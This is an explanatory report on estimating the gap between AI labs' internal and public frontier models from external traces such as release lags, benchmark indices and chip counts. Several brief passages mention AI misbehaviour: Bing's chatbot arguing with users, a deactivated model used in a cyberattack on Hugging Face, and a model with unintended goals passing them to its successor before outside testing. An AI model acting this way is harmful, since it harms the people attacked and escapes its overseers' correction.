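# Inferring internally deployed AI capability from external traces

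## What outsiders are trying to estimate

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. The companies that build the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use new models for their own work while customers still have the previous ones, and may never release some. The internal frontier is the most capable models in use inside these companies on a given date. The public frontier is the most capable models available outside them on that date, and the internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the two.

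Outsiders can test the public frontier. In late 2026 it included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which led one composite ranking that month, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Outsiders mostly cannot test the internal frontier, so analysts infer it from traces. A trace is anything observable from outside whose likelihood depends on what a company has in-house, such as a power contract, a job advertisement, a leaked model name, or an odd phrase in a safety report.

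### From pretraining to general release

Training a model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing and code. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters after each batch of errors. The run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months, so hardware and electricity use are among the traces outsiders can study. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Companies seldom disclose much about their base models, but in late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

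In post-training, the company trains the base model further on example answers, on human or automated ratings and on problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions, works through long tasks and refuses dangerous requests. The company can make several finished models from one base model, months apart. Some are never released to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which companies often use for their own research.

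Kwon and Casper treat a system as in internal use, rather than in development, once it is doing work and producing value within the organization. Staff may let it read private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, permissions that an outside customer's chatbot never gets. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) says this stage lasts months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says weeks or months and gives one firm case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was available in-house for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Because no customers depend on the internal model staying stable, a company can keep fine-tuning it without assigning new version numbers, so its capability can change without any visible sign.

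Limited access for partners often follows. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before its public release. According to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a restricted group of organizations in September 2026 and planned to open it to paying users within days. A model may also stay at this stage, publicly known but not part of the public frontier, as GPT-6 Cyber did when OpenAI limited it to approved security customers.

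Most public records log the date of general release, when any customer can use the model. Readers can easily mistake an announcement for a release. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 with leading benchmark scores, but nobody outside the company could use it yet, and Mowshowitz was scathing about this in *AI #192*. Release also doesn't completely close the gap between public and internal access, because vetted users or employees may be able to use the model without the refusals and filters that the public gets.

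### Why a company holds a model back

Safety testing is a genuine reason for withholding a model, and the one companies give most readily, but they don't all act on it in the same way. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards while Anthropic kept Mythos restricted, although Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged the two similarly capable of carrying out a cyberattack. An outsider who ranked the companies by what they withheld would have credited Anthropic with a much larger lead than the tests supported.

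Cost can also delay a release, because a company can afford to run an expensive model for a few thousand employees long before it can afford to run it for millions of customers, and waiting may make the model cheaper. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and $50 per million output tokens, about two and a half times the promotional price of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Eleven weeks later, its successor cost 20% less per token and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, scored higher on a test of professional work at under a third of the cost. Prices are only a rough guide to serving costs, since margins and competition also affect them.

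Releasing a model also lets rivals train their own systems on its answers, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI reported stronger protections against distillation in the safety document for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Research advantage is the motive that could keep models in-house longest, because a company that sells a model that speeds up AI research also speeds up its competitors. AI Frontiers expected this incentive to widen the gap between internal and public models as models approached the skill of human engineers, and pointed to a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and kept for its own staff.

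Competition, however, pushes companies to release models sooner. Since February 2024, the top place on Epoch AI's capability index has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A company that keeps a model to itself for six weeks can therefore lose most of the time it would have been the best product on the market. Which pressure is stronger may differ by company and model, and outsiders can't easily observe it.

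### Existence, capability and use

Kwon and Casper write that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do, or how the companies use them. Outsiders often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

In August 2025, for instance, the public knew that OpenAI had an unreleased model with gold-medal-level results in the leading school mathematics competition. This established that the model existed and was capable in one subject, but not whether it was good at the daily work of OpenAI's researchers. Statements about use, by contrast, describe how much a company relies on AI in its work but don't show whether it has a stronger unreleased model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes roughly 90% of the company's code, as Kwon and Casper recount, but Anthropic also sells the coding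 tool Claude Code to customers, so the share could be that high without any unreleased model. OpenAI reports that many of its employees use GPT-6.2 Sol by default, but Sol is the cheaper of two models it released the same day, so the model staff use most may not be the strongest one they have.

The people who ask want different things from the answer.

- Rival companies care chiefly about capability, because it bears on whether to hurry a release or to spend more on the next training run.
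- Rival states have a further interest in existence. AI Frontiers points out that a state which wants to reach the leading edge by theft would have to take the internal model, since copying a public one leaves it months behind.
- Regulators need to know about use, since a model that can change production code poses risks that the same model in a chat window does not. Kwon and Casper contrast their position with that of nuclear inspectors, who work on site with live monitoring data. The disclosure rules that now exist for AI ask for much less.
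- Forecasters care about use for another reason: if AI systems carry out much of a company's research, the next model may arrive sooner than public trends suggest.
- The public has the least access and a stake in all of it, because decisions about internal systems shape the products that people later get.

### When a trace is informative

A trace is informative to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this: it is how many times likelier the trace is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the update in one line:

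odds after the trace = odds before the trace × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that a company is a generation ahead in-house, then sees a trace that is three times as likely if the company is ahead, say 60% rather than 20%. In 100 such cases, the company would be ahead in 20, and the trace would appear in 12 of them. It would also appear in 16 of the 80 cases where the company is not ahead. The company would therefore be ahead in 12 of the 28 cases with the trace, or 43%. The trace more than doubles the probability, but the company is still probably not ahead.

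A trace that is equally likely whether or not the company has a stronger internal model has a ratio of one and should not change the estimate, however dramatic it looks. A record chip order can be such a trace, since a company that expects growing demand would place it either way. Not finding a trace is also some evidence. In the example, the trace fails to appear in 8 of the 20 cases with a stronger model and in 64 of the 80 without one, so an analyst who looked for it properly and found nothing should lower the estimate from 20% to 11%.

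Real traces rarely come with such clean numbers. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its "first externally released model" to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, a grade in its own risk framework. A company with an unreleased model already at that level would need the word "externally". A company without one might still use it, because the framework treats internal and external deployment separately. An analyst who judged the phrase 1.5 times as likely in the first case would raise a 20% estimate that the company had such a model to 27%. That ratio is a judgment that nobody can check against a large sample of past cases, because companies seldom disclose afterwards what they had and when. Companies also choose most of what they publish, so the analyst has to consider how likely a company was to make a statement as well as how likely the statement was to be true.

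### Two scales for capability

"A generation ahead" is too vague to estimate. Two public measures can quantify such a lead, but neither was designed for models that outsiders cannot access.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a single score for a model that Epoch AI, a research institute, combines from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview*, in a version from June 2026, counts 41 of them. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets it out at length. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

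1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. Between an ECI of 140 and one of 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the shallow one and from 25% to 72% on the steep one. Epoch fits everything at once and then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

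At the start of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch's table, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, gives a top score of 174 on an undated page that presumably includes the autumn's releases. Scores from different editions are not exactly comparable, because Epoch refits the whole model as results arrive. For example, Meta's Muse Spark has 155.1 in one table and 152.6 in another.

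Epoch calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". The index summarizes benchmark results and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so it needs a steady supply of tests that the newest models have not yet saturated. Companies can compute a version in-house, but this does not make estimation easier for outsiders. Anthropic's version draws mostly on its own private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to hugobowne's notes on the company's model card in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

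METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is the agent's time horizon. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, in human hours, rather than how long the agent can run by itself.

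A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The seven months in that title is the average doubling time since 2019, and the pace has probably been faster since 2024. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

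The tasks also limit the estimates. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human completion times are for people new to the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier work. It also publishes an estimate only after a model is public, and it skips some models, including GPT-5.5 as of August 2026.

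ECI has risen roughly in a straight line, while the time horizon has grown exponentially, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the horizon before comparing them. Converting a gap on either scale into months takes care. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average and by 8 ECI points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. Part of this mismatch may arise because capability rises in jumps as new models are released. An estimate of the gap between internal and public models should therefore state whether it is in points or months.

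The estimates are not very precise in either unit. The interval around Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points to each side, or two to three months of progress at the recent pace. An internal model six weeks ahead of the public frontier would fall within that margin even if Epoch could test it.

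## Estimating from the lag between training and release

The simplest estimate assumes that a company's private models follow the same path as its public ones, only earlier. If staff get each model three months before customers do, then the best model in-house today is the one customers will have in three months. That interval is the release lag: the time from a model's first internal use to its public release, or from the end of training where a company gives only that date. The estimate is then

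internal frontier = public frontier + release lag × rate of progress

At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a three-month lag equals 3.5 points and a seven-month lag about 8. Claude Fable 5 was at 162.5 in early September 2026, so the best internal model would have been at about 166 with a three-month lag and 171 with a seven-month lag.

Time horizons grow by doubling, so the lag multiplies the public figure instead of adding to it:

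internal horizon = public horizon × 2^(release lag ÷ doubling time)

If time horizons double every four months, a three-month lag multiplies them by about 1.7 and a seven-month lag by about 3.4. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so a model three months ahead would have had a horizon of about 20 hours, and one seven months ahead about 40 hours. Both figures are above 16 hours, the point past which METR doesn't trust its measurements. The estimate depends about as much on the doubling time as on the lag. If horizons double every seven months, the average since 2019, the multipliers fall to about 1.3 and 2.

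Strictly, the formula should use the rate of progress over the coming months, because today's internal model will be public later. Analysts know only the past rate, so they will underestimate the gap if progress is speeding up. The formula should also use the leading company's lag, since a company that holds back a weak model for a year does not advance the internal frontier.

Because companies release models in steps, the formula gives an average over time. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, each 4.7 points better than the last, and its staff get each one a month early. Staff are 4.7 points ahead of customers for one month in four, and use the same model as customers for the other three. The average gap is 1.2 points, which matches the formula for a one-month lag, but on any particular day the gap is either 4.7 points or zero. An analyst with good reason to think a release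 is near should expect a gap close to a full step.

Because capability rises in steps, it is also risky to convert a release lag into ECI points at the rate found by comparing open-weight and closed models. One such comparison found a four-month lag and an 8-point gap, and an earlier Epoch AI comparison found three months and about 7 points. Both imply at least two points per month, while the annual trend implies 1.2. The rates probably differ because these comparisons measure the time since closed models last had the same score, so a company that jumped six points yesterday is six points ahead but only one day ahead. A release lag is the time between two dates in the life of a single model, so converting it at the open-weight rate gives nearly double the correct figure.

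### Dating the known cases

Outsiders can date the lag for only a few models, and the dates mark different events. The most cited case is GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, count the same seven months from the end of pretraining, so the interval includes post-training as well as any waiting. Post-training seems to have taken most of that time, since OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, reports six months of alignment work. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an early GPT-4, was still arguing with users in February 2023. OpenAI had a powerful base model for seven months before release, but outsiders don't know when its staff first had a version good enough for daily work.

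The estimated lag for o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, is about ten months, counted from press reports of a secret project in November 2023 to the preview release on 12 September 2024. According to Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), two unnamed people said that staff had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Hetzner (2023), writing in Fortune, gave the project's name as Q*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) reports that a source told The Verge the board never received such a letter. That dispute is about the letter, and Buck and Anders treat the project's existence as settled. However, the link from Q* to o1 is an inference, and the reports describe a discovery, not a finished model. Ten months is probably a fair measure of how long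 OpenAI kept a line of research to itself, but the released version of o1 may have existed for much less time.

The estimated lag for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends on how one reads a vague statement. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that its training "was conducted 9-12 months ago", which the software developer Simon Willison calculated as roughly January to April 2024. He found this surprising because the model's training data has a cut-off of April 2024, and one would expect the data to stop when training starts. Anthropic released the model in June 2024, which gives a lag of two to five months. If Amodei meant the upgraded version that Anthropic released under the same name in October, the lag is six to nine months. At 14 points a year, a two-month lag corresponds to about 2 ECI points and a nine-month lag to more than 10.

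For later models, the best evidence usually comes from outside testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published dates on which companies gave outside groups early access. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The time between early access and release is a lower bound on the lag. METR received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so OpenAI had some form of GPT-5 for at least four weeks before release.

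The bound should run from the date testers first got access, since the test itself can be much shorter. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested GPT-5.5 for eight days but began three weeks before release. The bound can also be very loose, because a company may have had the model for a long time before inviting testers. Anthropic first gave Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken too long. Testers may also see a different version from the one customers get, so early access does not prove that the company already had the full capability of the released model.

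For two recent models, the companies themselves have published evidence of when internal use began. Anthropic dated the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice dated 7 August, described evaluations of GPT-6 Astra from the previous few days, so that model was running internally by early August.

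| Model | Start | End | Interval | What it measures | Source for the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months | Post-training plus waiting | OpenAI |
| o1 (preview) | November 2023, first reports of Q* | 12 September 2024 | about 10 months | Age of the research, not of the model | Reuters |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024, training | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months | Training to release; stage of training unclear | Amodei |
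| GPT-4o | early March 2024, tester access | 13 May 2024 | at least 2.5 months | Lower bound; testers saw unfinished versions | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025, tester access | 7 August 2025 | at least 4 weeks | Lower bound | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025, tester access | 29 September 2025 | at least 1 week | Lower bound | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025, tester access | 24 November 2025 | at least 11 days | Lower bound | miclchen |
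| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026, tester access | 5 February 2026 | at least 12 days | Lower bound | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, first internal use | 7 April 2026, announcement only | 6 weeks | Internal use to disclosure; no general release | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026, tester access | 23 April 2026 | at least 3 weeks | Lower bound | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, company disclosure | 3 September 2026, limited release | at least 27 days | Lower bound | OpenAI |

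Only the Mythos Preview row measures the lag from first internal use, and even there the starting point is ambiguous, because Anthropic gave staff an early version and kept working on it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI restricted internal deployment of Astra models for a period before making them more broadly available to staff as coding agents. A lag measured from first use by a small group of researchers will be longer than one measured from company-wide release.

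The end date can also vary. Astra's September release was limited at first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so measuring to general release would give a slightly longer lag. The choice of region can change the end date more. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* analyzed 375 model releases between June 2018 and May 2026 and found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU relative to the US, and 7% in the UK. EU users waited 71 extra days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model on the ECI, although developers there could use it through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans. For the internal-public gap, it makes sense to use the earliest general release anywhere, because a model that anyone in the US can buy is part of the public frontier even if Europeans are still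 waiting.

For Mythos Preview, the choice of end date more than doubles the estimate. Anthropic announced the model six weeks after first using it internally, an interval that corresponds to about 1.6 ECI points. On 9 June, fifteen weeks after that first use, it released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, for general use (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). This longer interval corresponds to about 4 points. The June end date is also uncertain, because US export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw Fable temporarily.

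### Models with no release date

Known lags come mostly from models that companies have released. The average leaves out models that are never released, which have no lag, and models still awaiting release, which are more likely to have long lags. The average is therefore too low. Statisticians call the models still awaiting release right-censored, because the analyst knows how long they have waited so far but not when the wait will end.

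A small invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose outsiders know when staff began using each of eight models. The company released five of them after 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 months. The other three are still in-house after 4, 5 and 6 months. The five finished lags add up to 15 months, which gives an average of 3. But the three unreleased models have also waited 15 months between them, and that average ignores all of it. A simple correction divides the total waiting time by the number of releases:

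(15 + 15) ÷ 5 = 6 months

The correction raises the estimated gap on the ECI from 3.5 points to 7. It crudely assumes that an unreleased model has the same chance of release in every month. A plain count avoids that assumption and also suggests that released models alone understate the lag. Only one of the five released models (20%) stayed in-house for more than three months, compared with four of all eight models (50%).

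Estimating the release lag only from models that have already been released would leave out the ones companies are still holding back, which are the models the estimate is about. Excluding unfinished cases was more reasonable when Epoch AI measured how long AI chip designs stay in use for frontier training, because its rule was a way to decide whether a design had gone out of use. It excluded any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, a threshold that covered 95% of the past intervals between such runs on the same design.

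Some models are unreleased because their developers never meant to sell them. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, including one it calls Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has deactivated an unnamed model that played a key role in the July 2026 cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The correction above would wrongly treat both models as awaiting release. OpenAI's model is also no longer part of the internal frontier.

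It is better to measure the lag for a level of capability than for a named model. The lag then runs from when staff first use a model at that level to when the public can use one at least as good, whoever made it. This gives Mythos Preview's lag an end date even though Anthropic never put the model on general sale, and Model 2's lag continues until a public model matches it. This measure is harder to apply, because an outsider must judge whether two models are equally capable without access to one of them.

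Two errors would instead exaggerate the gap. The first is to count a model as a long lag when the company abandoned it because it was no improvement. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely even in-house. Second, people remember GPT-4 and o1 partly because their lags were long, so lists like this one are more likely to include them than models that OpenAI released promptly. Neither error seems large enough to cancel the effect of the missing models, because most of the recent intervals in the table are lower bounds and the list of unreleased models contains only those that somebody chose to disclose. For the models of 2026, one month is a reasonable minimum for the leading company's lag, and three or four months would not be surprising.

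### Whether the lag is growing

The lags in the table fall from seven months in 2022 to a few weeks in 2026, but much of that is because the earlier lags are measured from the end of training and the later ones from the start of outside testing. It is fairer to compare only the time between outside testing and release. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before launch, though miclchen found no date on which they got access. The same interval was about two and a half months for GPT-4o, four weeks for GPT-5 and three weeks for GPT-5.5. This decline could mean that the lag between training and release shortened, or that OpenAI kept its models as long as before and gave testers less time.

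Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, drafted the post that he and Anders published. He believes the lag between training and release really has shortened, mainly because of growing competition. OpenAI could wait seven months to release GPT-4 because it was well ahead, but he doubts it could wait that long now. Companies tend to release models soon after they finish training and testing them, so he thinks employees no longer learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders do.

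Shlegeris's estimate that insiders are about 2.5 months ahead reflects more than the lag between training and release. He asked how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him, for making AI go well, as a job at a frontier company. The crystal ball would show everything that he would otherwise learn later from publications and rumour. On this measure, much of the insiders' advantage comes from knowing how companies train models to behave and how their managers respond to warning signs, and unreleased capability is a secondary part.

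The estimate probably also understates how far the public trails the companies. Shlegeris often talks to company researchers, so an ordinary outsider is further behind than he is. Each employee sees only one company's secrets, so the companies together know more than any one insider. The company staff he asked gave a similar median, but he did no proper survey and said he was uncertain. Putting 2.5 months into the formula would give about 3 ECI points, which is a plausible size for the gap, but the estimate is not evidence for it.

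*Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 AI Futures Notes post by a member of the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, raises the opposite concern, that safety delays and government restrictions are making the gap larger. Its examples are Anthropic's withholding of Mythos, which had already lasted four months, the US export controls on Claude Fable, and the government's restriction on public deployment of GPT-5.6. Several laws also impose requirements at public release. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model to the public.

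The post recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It argues that the danger arises earlier, when a company uses a new model in-house for AI research and the model helps to build its successor. If the model has goals that its makers didn't intend, or serves only a small group of people, it can pass those goals on before any customer sees either model, so a safety test at public release would come too late. The delay also keeps the strongest systems in a few hands, leaves society less time to react, and denies outside safety researchers the best tools for their work.

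The author tentatively favours releasing models sooner, despite several objections. Early public release gives criminals access to dangerous capabilities, and delay probably reduces that risk in the short term. The author finds the effect less clear over several years, because gradual release lets many defenders prepare. Public release also speeds up rivals' research and lets them distil the model, which the author considers plausibly the largest drawback. Delaying public release might also build support for slowing internal work.

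The argument depends on whether safety delays fall only on customers, and OpenAI's delays in the summer of 2026 also slowed its own research. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back larger runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed parts of Astra's release. OpenAI wrote elsewhere that its new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". If a company delays a release by four weeks and also stops internal progress for two, the lag grows by only two weeks, or about half an ECI point. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work, so its internal progress slowed without stopping, and outsiders can't tell how much of the release delay this slowdown offset. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview fits the AI Futures worry better,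 because staff could use the model throughout the months when the public could not.

*Model access for third-parties*, also from June 2026, forecasts that public models will probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months. The author accepts that earlier lags did outsiders little harm, because they lasted only a few weeks and successive models were very similar. The author expects lags to grow, mainly because governments are slow and will take a larger part in release decisions, but also because models will need more vetting. Companies' desire for revenue favors earlier release, but the author doesn't expect it to outweigh these pressures. Even a constant lag would matter more if AI began to speed up its own development, which both this author and Shlegeris think could happen.

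The same post ranks non-release above delay as a cause of unequal access. Its author gave perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that anyone could buy. One reader objected that AI companies could hardly keep their revenue growing without releasing better models. Another replied that they might keep improving models built on older pretraining runs and making them cheaper, while outsiders never got the largest new one. The objection has held up so far, since OpenAI had put GPT-6 Astra and its successor on sale by November 2026. Outsiders would find it hard to detect the situation described in the reply, because companies would keep releasing models with new names and better scores while the lag behind the newest base model grew.

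## Counting the hardware from chip sales, sites and electricity

A company can keep a model's name and test scores secret, but it needs chips to train the model and more chips to run it. The chips that leading companies use cost billions of dollars, fill large buildings and draw as much electricity as a city, so suppliers, regulators and satellite operators all hold some record of them. An outsider who can count a company's chips can put an upper limit on what it could be running in-house. This can rule out a very large secret model at a company with few chips, but the outsider can't tell from the count alone whether a company with many chips has one.

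Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. To convert another chip, an analyst divides its peak speed by the H100's. Epoch AI warns that chips have strengths and weaknesses this ratio leaves out, so two companies with the same count won't necessarily get the same work done.

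### From chip sales to owners

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter. Analysts divide that revenue by an estimated average price to estimate the number of chips sold. They make similar estimates for chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By January 2026 the total exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, which need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

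Epoch AI then divides the total among buyers. Nvidia discloses only the share of its data-center revenue that comes from its largest customers as a group, so Epoch AI starts from financial analysts' estimates for each one. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centers, and Microsoft presumably buys few gaming chips, so it accounted for a little over 21% of data-center revenue. Large buyers also pay 5% to 10% less per server than smaller ones, so they get 3% to 6% more chips for their money than the average price implies. The large buyers' shares must add up to the group share Nvidia discloses, which for most of 2025 was about half of data-center revenue for the big cloud companies, not counting Meta.

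Companies' capital spending provides a further check. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue at about 11%. If that share had held through 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even as Meta invested heavily in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to about 13%. The check works less well for Google and Amazon, because both spend a lot on chips of their own design and Amazon also builds warehouses.

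Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Epoch AI has no full breakdown of owners for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, and it estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips, often to a server assembler, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that another half a quarter to two quarters pass before the chips are running. Under that assumption, about 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were in operation.

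### From owners to the companies that use the chips

The owner of a chip is often not the company whose models run on it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google and Meta own huge fleets of chips but use much of them for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. Analysts therefore also need evidence from cloud bills, contracts and statements about power.

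Two separate estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity nearly agree for the end of 2025 but differ more for the end of 2024. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's added power went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and gets 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. The second estimate starts from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, estimates the rate of spending at the end of the year and divides by the hourly rental price, which gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method gives 506,000.

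The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because the main figure comes from a rival. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which offers some support for a large total.

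Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Company or division | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Power disclosed by the company |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips, with an estimated share for DeepMind |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
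| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips, with an estimated share for the lab |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Company filings and site estimates |

The five companies' totals add up to about 6 million, out of a world total of over 15 million. An analyst who used growth in chip sales to measure the leading developers' hardware would mostly be counting chips held by others, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* also argues. The order of the companies is uncertain too. DeepMind's interval covers most of OpenAI's, so DeepMind may well have had more hardware than OpenAI.

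Cloud contracts can update these figures, but converting their dollar values to chip counts has become risky. In August 2025, large customers paid about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour. Google has since agreed to rent 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, roughly three times the 2025 price. An analyst who knew only the contract's value and used the 2025 price would have estimated about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Contract values are much more useful when the number of chips is also public.

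### Finding and measuring a site

Site surveys start from buildings rather than financial data. Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, company announcements and earlier satellite searches. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

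Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI data center has rows of cooling units with fans beside the building or on its roof, a line of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation nearby. In the United States, the generators usually require an air-quality permit, and gas turbines need one too. The permit lists the generators' number and size, and may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Grid operators can also reveal a project early. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported its new large loads in 2024, many of them data centers.

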